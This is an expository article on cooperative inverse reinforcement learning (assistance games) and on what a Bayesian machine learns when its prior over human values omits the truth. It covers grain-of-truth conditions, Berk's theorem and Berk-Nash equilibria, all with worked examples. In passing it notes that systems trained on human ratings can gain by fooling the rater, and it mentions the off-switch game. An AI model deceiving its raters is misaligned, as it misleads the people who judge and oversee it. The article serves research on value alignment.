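# Can cooperative inverse reinforcement learning be made to work? Wrong priors over human values and the grain-of-truth problem

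## What cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The model is a game in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff. That payoff depends on the human's values, which only the human knows, so the machine has to infer them from what the human does while it is already trying to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act in ways that serve the people around it. Most researchers now call it an assistance game, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) treats the two names as synonyms.

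### Rewards, policies and planning in reverse

Much planning in artificial intelligence starts from a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less.

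Somebody has to write the reward function, and they can get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell et al. repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Better planning would not help, because the robot is already maximizing the reward function it was given, and that function is wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, which is the reverse of planning, where behaviour is derived from a given reward function. Usually many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a machine with unlimited data can learn how its environment works, but cannot learn a person's goal unless it also assumes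 something about how goals lead to behaviour. Every method in this family needs such an assumption.

IRL infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The 2016 paper gives two reasons why having a machine maximise that function doesn't solve the problem. The first is that the machine would adopt the person's reward function as its own, so if it inferred from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example on the podcast AXRP, of a robot that watches someone's morning routine and then washes its own face. This is easy to fix by giving the machine one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and having it treat everything it learns as information about that objective.

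IRL's other, deeper flaw is that it assumes the person does the task well and acts as though nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person with a new assistant would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the assistant would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't allow for this teaching and questioning, because one party performs the task and the other only watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell therefore included both parties in the decision problem.

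### The definition

A CIRL game consists of seven things:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the machine.
- T, the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter θ fixes what the human values, and θ* denotes the true one.
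- R, a single reward function for both players, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees θ, but the machine does not. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did before the game moves to the next state. In some later versions, the human moves first within the round and the machine responds. The human's policy can depend on θ and everything that has happened so far, while the machine's can depend only on the states and actions so far. Each round's reward counts towards the machine's score, but the machine cannot condition on it, because a stream of observed rewards would reveal θ.

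Economists have long studied a related case, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to get good work out of an employee who has his own aims. In CIRL the machine has no aims of its own, so any misalignment comes from missing information. This gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include either.

The same feature separates the approach from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI assistants on people's ratings of their outputs. A system that maximises ratings can gain by fooling the rater. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that deceiving the human gains the system nothing extra in an assistance game, because the score depends on θ itself. Their argument holds for the game as defined, but a machine in somebody's house has no access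 to θ and can only act on its beliefs about it, so the quality of those beliefs is central.

### How the machine learns from a choice

The machine starts with a prior, its probabilities over Θ before it has seen anything. To update the prior it needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each human action is for each θ. The usual one is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

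Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the human can expect from taking action a in state s when θ describes her values. A person who behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational. She sometimes makes mistakes, but the more expected reward an action would lose, the less likely she is to take it. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best action.

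Take the smallest possible case. A person chooses between options A and B. Under hypothesis θ_A, option A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, and under θ_B it is the other way round. The machine gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and assumes β = 1. If θ_A is true, the chance that she picks A is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), about 0.73. If θ_B is true, it is about 0.27. She picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance that the hypothesis gave to the observed choice, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

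0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

So one choice of A moves the machine's probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so after three choices in total the odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A choice of B would undo one choice of A.

The figure of 0.95 depends as much on the human model as on the person's choices. With β = 0.1, the same three choices would have brought the machine only to 0.57, and with β = 5, a single choice would have taken it past 0.99. But a higher β is not always more informative. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the machine assumed its teacher was, and the machine did best at an intermediate value. It learned nothing when it assumed the teacher acted at random, and too many values of θ predicted the same path when it assumed perfect rationality.

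### Why the belief is enough, and why teaching pays

Planning for two players who hold different information can be very hard. In the general case, each player must track what the other might have seen, what the other might think about that, and so on. The computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because the human's only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

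Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see but does not know θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for acting when part of the state is hidden. Each hidden state is a world state paired with a θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possibilities. The coordinator can achieve anything that two players can achieve in the game.

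It follows that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its current probabilities over Θ. The machine therefore needs to remember only its belief. The rest of the theory relies on this result. Solving the reduced problem still takes a lot of computation, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a repeated version even getting close to the optimum is computationally intractable.

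Once the belief is part of the state, an action can be worth taking because it changes the belief. In the 2016 paper's example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own two items, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that sees two staples infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the machine's. This is her best plan whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a person who ignored the machine would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

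The navigation task shows the same effect on a larger scale. A simulated human either headed straight for the spot with the highest reward on a grid or took a route chosen to show the machine where all the good spots were. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive route cut the machine's regret, the reward it lost through not knowing θ, from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. Because the human was simulated, the result shows how much teaching helps a machine of this kind, but not whether people teach that way.

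A machine that does not expect to be taught can fail to learn what a person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a block-building task with two target shapes. For the shape the person wants, the only best next move is to put a block at the side; for the other shape, putting it on top is equally good. If the machine assumes that she builds as if alone and never errs, a block at the side has probability 1 under the true shape and ½ under the wrong one. Seeing that move raises the machine's belief in the true shape from b to only 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.25 rises to 0.4, so the machine still builds the wrong shape. If the belief starts below one third, nothing she can do in that round will prevent this. The problem disappears when the machine assumes that she picks her moves to be informative, because someone who wanted the other shape would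 then have put the block on top.

Asking is useful for the same reason as teaching. In the earlier example, if the machine must now choose between A and B for the person, a guess at a belief of 0.5 gives an average reward of half a unit. A truthful answer from her raises this to a full unit, so the machine should ask if the burden of the question is less than half a unit. After she has chosen A three times, guessing already gives an average of 0.95, so asking can add at most 0.05.

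### What the set-up assumes

All these results hold within the game, which assumes a good deal about the person and what the machine knows.

1. Both players know the prior. The human can teach well only if she can tell what the machine currently believes, and for that she needs to know where it started. Where a prior over human values should come from is largely open. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting it to data for a product with many users and making it as broad as possible for worst-case analysis, and he said that much of the work on assistance games lacks a rigorous account.

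2. θ does not change. If θ stands for what a person feels like today, this is plainly false, as he granted in the same interview. It becomes more plausible if θ stands for what would be good for her overall.

3. The human knows θ from the start. This pulls against the previous assumption, since the more θ looks like a person's lasting welfare, the less likely she is to know it. Someone who has never tasted tea or coffee does not reveal a preference by picking one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) covers the case where the person is still finding out what she likes, and in its simulations a machine that took her for a slightly noisy expert could leave her worse off than no help at all.

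4. θ* lies in Θ. Within the game this cannot fail, because θ comes from the same distribution that the machine uses as its prior. Outside it, a designer writes down Θ, and a person arrives whose values nobody drew from anything.

5. The human model is right. In the example above, someone who takes A three times because it stands nearer also drives the belief to 0.95. Perfect rationality on both sides would not settle the matter either. Hadfield-Menell shows that one game can have several optimal pairs of policies in which the machine reads the same human action in opposite ways, so the two players must also have hit on the same pair. The coordinator in the proof takes care of this by programming both of them, which the 2016 paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

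There is also only one human. With several, Fickinger and colleagues warn, each may have a reason to misstate what she wants.

Some errors in these assumptions do less harm than others. If the machine had begun with a probability of 0.01 for θ_A, three choices of A would have raised it only to 0.17, but ten would have raised it above 0.99. If it had begun at zero, no number of choices would have changed it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Hadfield-Menell that a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. Learning theorists call the requirement that the prior give the truth some positive weight the grain-of-truth condition. The off-switch game formalizes the hope that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off, and that hope also depends on what the machine is uncertain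 about. Nobody has a complete list of the things people might value, or an exact account of how they act on them, so it matters what a CIRL machine does when the person in front of it is not among the people it considers possible.

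## What the machine's prior must contain: the grain-of-truth condition

Game theorists made the grain-of-truth condition exact in the early 1990s, while studying players who try to predict one another.

### The condition in repeated games

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game with each other forever. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the others' strategies, where a strategy is a rule that gives the next move, or the probability of each move, after any history of play. Each player starts with probabilities over the strategies the others might be using, updates them after every round, and plays whatever then has the highest expected payoff. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, all of them eventually predict the game accurately, and their play comes close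 to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

The simplest way to be compatible is to give the true strategies some positive probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose one player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", and gives every t some probability. This prior contains a grain of truth if the opponent plays the version with t = 50, but not if the opponent defects in every third round and cooperates otherwise, so in that second case the guarantee does not apply.

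The prediction part of the result holds whether or not the players are rivals. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) take one player's viewpoint and treat everything else, including the rules of the game and the other players' strategies, as a single environment. An environment gives a probability for each next observation, given the history so far and the player's action. For a household machine, the environment is the house and the person who lives there.

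### A stronger and a weaker form

Write μ for the true environment and ξ for the machine's overall forecast, which is the average of its hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues define the condition in two strengths:

- Positive weight: μ is one of the machine's hypotheses and has a prior weight w greater than zero.
- Absolute continuity: any event that has probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. In other words, the machine has not ruled out anything that could happen.

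Both definitions also require that a player's best strategy, given these beliefs, be among the strategies the players consider possible. This requirement matters when the other party is also learning, and it creates the grain-of-truth problem. Accurate forecasting requires only the part listed above.

Positive weight implies absolute continuity, because ξ gives every event at least w times its true probability. The converse fails, as an example in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. In a household version of the example, the machine believes that a person chooses between tea and coffee each morning by tossing a fair coin. In truth, she takes tea with probability 2/3 each morning until she first takes coffee, and tosses a fair coin every morning after that. After t mornings of tea, the machine's probability for that history is (3/4)ᵗ times the true one. This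 ratio is 0.056 after ten mornings and keeps shrinking towards zero, so no fixed positive w satisfies the bound. Absolute continuity still holds, because she takes coffee eventually with probability 1, and the machine's forecasts are exactly right from then on.

Absolute continuity still requires more than giving every finite stretch of behaviour a positive probability. The Boltzmann model does that much, because it gives every action some probability. But this guarantees only that the machine never has to update on an observation to which it had given probability zero, where Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Suppose the machine is certain that she takes tea on one morning in three, at random, when in truth she takes it on two in three. Any finite record of mornings is possible under both descriptions. In the long run, though, tea will make up more than half of the mornings, and the machine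 gives that event probability zero.

### Why a small weight is enough

With positive weight, a short calculation gives a limit on how wrong the machine's forecasts can be. For every history x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging the left-hand side over histories drawn from μ gives the KL divergence between the truth and the forecast. The divergence over the first n rounds is the sum of the expected errors in each round, so the total expected error is at most ln(1/w), however long the machine runs.

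If the true environment has a weight of one in a million, this limit is about 13.8 nats. When a person picks option A with probability 0.73 and the machine predicts even odds, its expected error is about 0.11 nats per round, so it would reach the limit after about 125 such rounds. These expected errors are never negative and their sum is finite, so they must shrink towards zero. No more than 1,381 rounds can have an expected error above 0.01 nats. The limit rises slowly as the weight falls, and at one in a trillion it is 27.6 nats, only twice as much.

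Leike also counts wrong guesses. If the person's behaviour is completely regular, each wrong guess means that the machine gave her true next action a probability of at most one half, so the probability it has given to the whole true history at least halves. That probability can never fall below w, so if w is one in a million, the machine can never make more than 19 wrong guesses. If her behaviour is noisy, even a machine with the correct model of her would sometimes guess wrong, so the fair measure is how many more mistakes the learning machine makes than that one. If she always picks between two options and takes the likelier one with probability 0.73 or more, Leike's bound puts the expected number of extra mistakes below 60 over all time.

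Absolute continuity gives no such figure in advance, but it does guarantee learning, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then with probability one under μ, their forecasts of the entire future converge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero. The proof, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it, follows the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as the history x grows. Absolute continuity makes this ratio settle at a positive, finite number. The gap between the forecasts is proportional to how much the forecaster should expect the ratio to keep moving, so it vanishes as the ratio settles. Where absolute continuity fails, the gap can remain at its maximum of one forever.

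None of this helps a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and the result is still zero. Leike calls such a hypothesis "refuted from the beginning". The probabilities of the other hypotheses still add up to one, so the machine can become almost certain of something false without any of those probabilities looking unusual.

### When each single value has probability zero

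Many designs let θ vary continuously, for instance as a list of weights on features of the world. A continuous prior gives every exact value of θ probability zero, including the true one, but a machine with such a prior can still learn.

QuantEcon simulates this case with two agents watching a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Both have continuous priors that cover every bias between 0 and 1, but one initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. Their predictions for the next flip both approach 0.65, and over 600 flips the gap between their beliefs about the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23. However, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to this coin because absolute continuity fails. The event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65 has a true probability of one, but both agents give it probability zero.

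Here the prior must put weight near the truth. For every ε greater than zero, the set of θ whose forecasts lie within ε nats per round of the true ones (a KL neighbourhood of the truth) must have some positive prior probability m. The earlier calculation then bounds the total expected error over n rounds by ln(1/m) + nε. The average error per round is therefore at most ε plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Since this holds for every ε, the average error goes to zero.

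The total error no longer has a fixed limit, but it grows slowly. A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives any history of n flips at least 1/(n + 1) times its true probability, so the total error is at most ln(n + 1). That is 6.9 nats after a thousand flips and 13.8 after a million. The machine's forecasts also agree with the true probabilities only in a weaker sense. It can forecast the next few choices to any desired accuracy, but Leike notes that no learner can come to agree with the true probabilities over the entire infinite future for every possible bias.

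The neighbourhoods consist of values that give similar forecasts, and these need not be numerically close in θ. Under the Boltzmann model, numerically close values usually do give similar forecasts, because a small change in θ shifts the probability of each choice only a little. If the machine assumes perfect rationality, a small change in θ can change which action is best, and the KL divergence between the two forecasts is then infinite. Worse, a single mistake by the person permanently reduces the probability of her true values to zero.

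### The three things a CIRL prior has to cover

A CIRL machine's next observation depends on the person's true values, how she turns those values into actions, and how the world responds to both her actions and the machine's. A hypothesis about the environment combines all three, and the grain-of-truth condition requires the machine's prior to assign positive probability to the true combination.

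Putting prior weight on the true θ does little good if the machine's model of the world or of the human is wrong. Suppose the machine is certain that the coffee is in the left-hand cupboard, but someone has moved it to the right. Every morning it watches the human open the right-hand cupboard, and it grows more confident that she wants the tea it believes is there. A machine with the right map of the kitchen can make the same mistake if its model of the human doesn't allow for people taking whatever is nearest.

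The prior must also give weight to the true combination of parts, not just to each part separately. For example, a prior might include careful shoppers who want to save money and impulsive shoppers who want nice things, but give no weight to impulsive shoppers who want to save money, even though it gives weight to both traits.

If the prior treats the values, the human model and the dynamics as independent, the weight of the true combination is the product of the three weights, and the limit on the error is the sum of three limits. Suppose the true values have a weight of one in a thousand, the true human model one in a hundred and the true dynamics one in ten. The true combination then has a weight of one in a million, and the limit of 13.8 nats is the sum of 6.9 for the values, 4.6 for the human model and 2.3 for the dynamics.

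The original CIRL game takes the dynamics and the human model as given, so the machine in effect puts all its prior weight on a single candidate for each. In the earlier choice between A and B, suppose the person prefers A and her real β is 2, but the machine assumes β = 1. She picks A with probability 0.88, while the machine predicts 0.73 even once it is sure of her preference. The error is about 0.067 nats per choice, and it never shrinks. After 206 choices, the machine's total error is larger than it would have been if its prior had given the right β a weight of one in a million.

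Doubling the number of equally likely hypotheses adds at most ln 2, about 0.7 nats, to the total error over all time, while leaving out the true hypothesis can add more error every round. This is a good argument for broad priors, but it covers only data, not computation. Uncertainty about the human model or the dynamics multiplies the number of hidden states in CIRL's planning problem.

### Predicting her, knowing her values and acting well

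Everything so far concerns forecasts of what the machine will observe. A CIRL machine needs those forecasts to learn what the person values and to act usefully on that knowledge, but the grain-of-truth condition doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

Suppose that under one hypothesis our person values A at 1 and B at 0, and under another she dislikes both, valuing A at −1 and B at −2. In the Boltzmann model only the difference between the options matters, so she picks A with probability 0.73 under either hypothesis. However many choices the machine observes, the odds between the two hypotheses stay at their prior value. The machine can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition and predict her choice probabilities exactly, yet still be unable to tell whether to bring her an A unasked or leave her alone. Formal results on how much behaviour can reveal about values depend on the human model.

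This also limits the case for broad priors. A person who values two options at 2 and 0, with β = 1, behaves exactly like one who values them at 1 and 0, with β = 2. A machine that knows β can infer from these choices whether the person values the first option at 2 or 1, but one that might be wrong about β must also consider other possibilities for it, and then these choices alone no longer distinguish the two. So a prior broad enough to contain the truth may also contain more false hypotheses that no amount of this evidence can rule out.

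Accuracy at guessing a person's next action is weaker evidence still. Leike gives the example of a coin that lands heads one time in three and a learner who thinks it lands heads one time in four. The learner would bet on tails every time, as would someone who knew the true odds, so the learner makes no more mistakes than that person and never needs to have the right probabilities. A designer who tests a machine only on how often it correctly guesses the person's choice could miss this kind of error, which would matter as soon as the machine had to weigh a small chance of doing harm.

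The other gap is between accurate beliefs and good actions. A Bayesian machine learns what happens under the policy it follows, and it may never find out what would have happened under a better one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that this can happen even when the prior contains a grain of truth, if one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. For example, suppose a machine is deciding whether to clear out a person's attic. Either she would be glad of the space, and clearing it is worth 10, or the boxes hold things she could never replace, and clearing it is worth −100. The machine gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and it is true. The expected value of clearing the attic is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the machine leaves it alone. As long as it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its forecasts are accurate but it never learns that clearing the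 attic would be better.

Leaving the attic alone is a sensible choice given those beliefs, so the fault is hard to fix by making the machine take more risks. Thompson sampling does explore enough. The machine picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. Leike proved that the value of this policy converges to that of the best one, but his bound on how much the machine loses along the way also assumes that it can recover from its mistakes. That assumption fails here because the boxes are irreplaceable. Nine times in ten, Thompson sampling would clear the attic at once, even if the boxes mattered.

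CIRL has a better remedy, because the machine can ask the person. A truthful answer about the attic raises the expected value from 0, for doing nothing, to 9. But this works only if she knows the answer and the machine's model of her lets it interpret her reply correctly, so the remedy depends on the same prior. A very broad prior does not by itself prevent failure. Leike shows that AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some weight to every computable environment, can behave disastrously if those weights are badly chosen.

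### Where less would do

In other respects the condition is stricter than a useful machine needs. The machine that assumed β = 1 for a person with β = 2 fails even absolute continuity, and its forecasts stay wrong forever. But each time she picks A, the odds move towards the hypothesis that she prefers A, and when the machine has to choose for her, it correctly chooses A.

Forecasts can also become accurate most of the time under weaker assumptions. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible measures and merging* (1996), introduced a standard called almost weak merging, which requires good forecasts of the near future at all but a vanishing share of moments. A machine meets this standard if the ratio of a history's true probability to the probability the machine gave it grows more slowly than exponentially. It could forecast a completely predictable person perfectly except in rounds 10, 100,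 1,000 and so on, where its forecasts were no better than a coin toss, and still meet the standard. Those errors may still matter, since one of those rounds could involve the attic.

To choose the right action, it can be enough for the machine to consider a θ under which the same actions are best as under the true one. In the earlier example, the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Fifty of each is best for every θ between 4/9 and 5/9. If the person's true θ is 0.49 and the machine considers only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it gives her true value no weight, but if it settles on 0.5 it will still make 50 of each, as she wants.

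How close the machine's estimate of θ must be to the true value depends on the options. Suppose the machine could also make 20 paperclips and 79 staples. At θ = 0.49 this is worth 50.09, slightly more than 50 of each, while at θ = 0.5 it is worth only 49.5. If the true value is 0.49, a machine that believes 0.5 will make 50 of each, and she loses 0.09. A designer who cannot list the decisions in advance cannot say exactly which values of θ would be good enough, but a machine with the right features and slightly wrong weights will often do only a little worse. We can't expect the loss to be small if she cares about something that is missing from every θ the machine considers, such as the noise it makes at night.

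## What the machine learns when the true values are missing from its prior

A machine whose prior excludes the true values still updates its beliefs after every observation. Those beliefs usually converge, and statisticians have known since the 1960s what they converge to.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses may all be false. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

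Two hypotheses are enough to see why. Let K₁ and K₂ be their divergences from the truth. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and the logarithm of this ratio averages K₂ − K₁. After t observations, roughly,

odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 ≈ prior odds × exp(t · (K₂ − K₁)).

If K₁ is smaller, the odds grow exponentially and the learner becomes almost certain of hypothesis 1. The average rate of growth depends only on the gap between the two divergences, so it makes no difference how badly hypothesis 1 fits. Divergences of 5 and 5.1 produce the same confidence, at the same average speed, as divergences of 0 and 0.1, even though hypothesis 1 is true only in the second case.

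Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version for continuous parameters. The posterior probability of any closed set of hypotheses that leaves out the best-fitting ones shrinks exponentially, and faster the worse the set fits. The result requires a bounded set of parameters, a prior that gives weight to every part of that set, and hypotheses that never rule out what actually happens. The Boltzmann model meets the last requirement.

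Dropping Bayes' rule would not help, because maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, leads to the same result. The machine also gets no warning from its own calculations. A theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that a Bayesian's beliefs converge with probability one, but that probability comes from the prior, so the guarantee does not cover data from a source the prior leaves out.

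### A person who cares about safety

An invented example puts numbers on this. A person drives to work by route A or route B and cares about safety. A is slightly safer, and she picks it on 60% of days, each day independently. The machine considers only two hypotheses: that she cares about comfort, which predicts A on 80% of days, or that she cares about speed, which predicts A on 30%. Their divergences from the truth are

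comfort: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats
speed: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192 nats.

The gap is 0.087 nats per choice. If the machine starts at even odds, the expected log odds in favour of comfort after 100 choices are 8.7, which corresponds to odds of about 6,000 to 1.

Those odds assume she takes A exactly 60 times in 100. The number varies, and in nearly a quarter of cases it will be 56 or lower, which makes speed the more probable hypothesis. If she takes A only 50 times, the machine favours speed by about 800,000 to 1. After 100 choices, the machine will favour one hypothesis or the other by more than 100 to 1 in three cases out of four. The better hypothesis takes far longer to come out ahead reliably, and after 1,000 choices speed still leads in about one case in 200.

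The machine also predicts her choices less well after watching her. At even odds, its forecast for route A was the average of 80% and 30%, or 55%, with an error of 0.005 nats. Once nearly all its probability is on comfort, it forecasts 80%, and the error is about twenty times as large. The misfit is easy to detect, since comfort predicts 80 trips by A in 100, give or take four, and she made 60. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so updating doesn't show that both fit poorly.

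Now a new road opens, route C, which is smoother than A and just as fast but crosses a railway line with no barrier. The machine must choose between A and C for her. C is better if she cares about comfort and equal to A if she cares about speed, so the machine chooses C. It would have done the same if it had thought the two possibilities equally likely. It gains nothing by asking her first, because no answer it considers possible would make A the better choice.

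If C were somewhat slower, false confidence would add to the harm. The machine would have a reason to ask while it was unsure between comfort and speed, but almost no reason once the odds reached 6,000 to 1.

Suppose she is offered C on other days and always refuses. She would choose C over A 80% of the time if she cared about comfort and 50% of the time if she cared about speed, so each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of speed by 2.5. Ten refusals are enough to cancel the 6,000 to 1 odds in favour of comfort, and after twenty the machine puts the odds at about 15,000 to 1 that she cares about speed. It still chooses C for her, because the two roads are equally fast and there is still a small probability that she cares about comfort. No number of refusals will change this, since C is at least as good as A under every hypothesis the machine considers.

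### When the machine's actions decide what it sees

Berk's learner only observes. A machine that helps someone also affects what it will observe next. If it always drives her by route C, for example, it stops seeing which way she would have gone. The machine's actions therefore affect which hypothesis fits best, while also depending on which hypothesis it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this loop. It consists of a way of behaving and a belief that meet two conditions:

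- The behaviour is optimal given the belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where each action's divergence counts in proportion to how often the learner takes that action.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The proof covers one player or several, and assumes that players get small random shocks to their payoffs. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to the kind of sequential problem that CIRL uses. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that even when the machine's behaviour never settles, its beliefs keep tracking whichever hypotheses best fit the mix of actions taken so far.

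A machine with a correct model can also hold false beliefs, but only about things it does not observe. For example, if it never clears the attic, it never learns that its owner would be glad to have the space. A machine with a misspecified model can be wrong even about what it sees every day, and trying more things may not correct the error.

#### Settling on a false belief

A model of overconfidence in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey carries over easily to a machine that cooks. Suppose the amount a person eats is

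(skill + effort) × θ + noise,

where θ is how much she cares about good food. The true skill and the true θ are both 1, but the machine is certain that its skill is 2. The benefit to her is the amount she eats, and an effort of a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals θ.

If the machine cooks with the right effort of 1 for a long time, she eats 2 units on average. The machine thinks it has served 3 units of quality, so it concludes that θ is 2/3 and cuts its effort to 2/3. She then eats 1.67, the machine thinks it has served 2.67, and its estimate falls to 0.625. The process ends at 0.618, where the estimate and the effort match.

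At that point the machine predicts exactly how much she eats, since (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 and (1 + 0.618) × 1 both equal 1.618. It has misjudged her values because it misjudged itself, and nothing it observes will ever contradict it. Each adjustment lowered her benefit net of effort, which has dropped from 1.5 to about 1.43. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), whose earlier work this model simplifies, proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of models with continuous states and actions where a single number summarizes the belief.

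The damage can be much larger, as another example in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* shows. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. A poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one, because extreme results are rarely repeated. The instructor does not allow for this and attributes the change to the feedback.

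An instructor who began by criticizing every below-average performance and praising the rest would see students improve by 0.8 standard deviations after criticism, on average, and decline by 0.8 after praise. Criticism would then seem worth using more often, even when it is undeserved. In the model, only a penalty for dishonest feedback limits this. If the penalty for criticizing a performance s standard deviations above average is 2s, the instructor ends up praising only the best 19% of performances, and as the penalty falls towards zero, the instructor ends up criticizing everyone. A coaching machine with the same gap in its model could reach the same conclusion from accurate records.

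A learner would not reach some equilibria. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a learner can settle on an action only if it is optimal under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses, because beliefs may keep shifting among hypotheses that fit equally well. If the action is strictly optimal under all those beliefs, a learner with suitable starting beliefs will settle on it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

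Their result is stronger for a learner who thinks its actions do not affect the outcomes it observes. Any such strict equilibrium then has some chance of being the final outcome, whatever prior weights the learner starts with. This applies to a machine that assumes a person would behave the same whatever the machine did. Its designer cannot rule out a bad equilibrium by shifting weight among the hypotheses already in the prior.

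#### Never settling

Beliefs can also keep moving forever. In Berk's example, which involves no actions, a coin is fair but the learner believes that it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time. The learner starts with even odds on the two hypotheses, so its initial forecast of 50% heads is exactly right. Both hypotheses fit equally well. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds wander at random. After 100 tosses, ten more heads than tails would be ordinary, and it would leave the learner 59,000 to 1 sure of 75%. Later the learner will be just as sure of 25%, and it will switch between the two infinitely often. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie produces the same swings for a long time.

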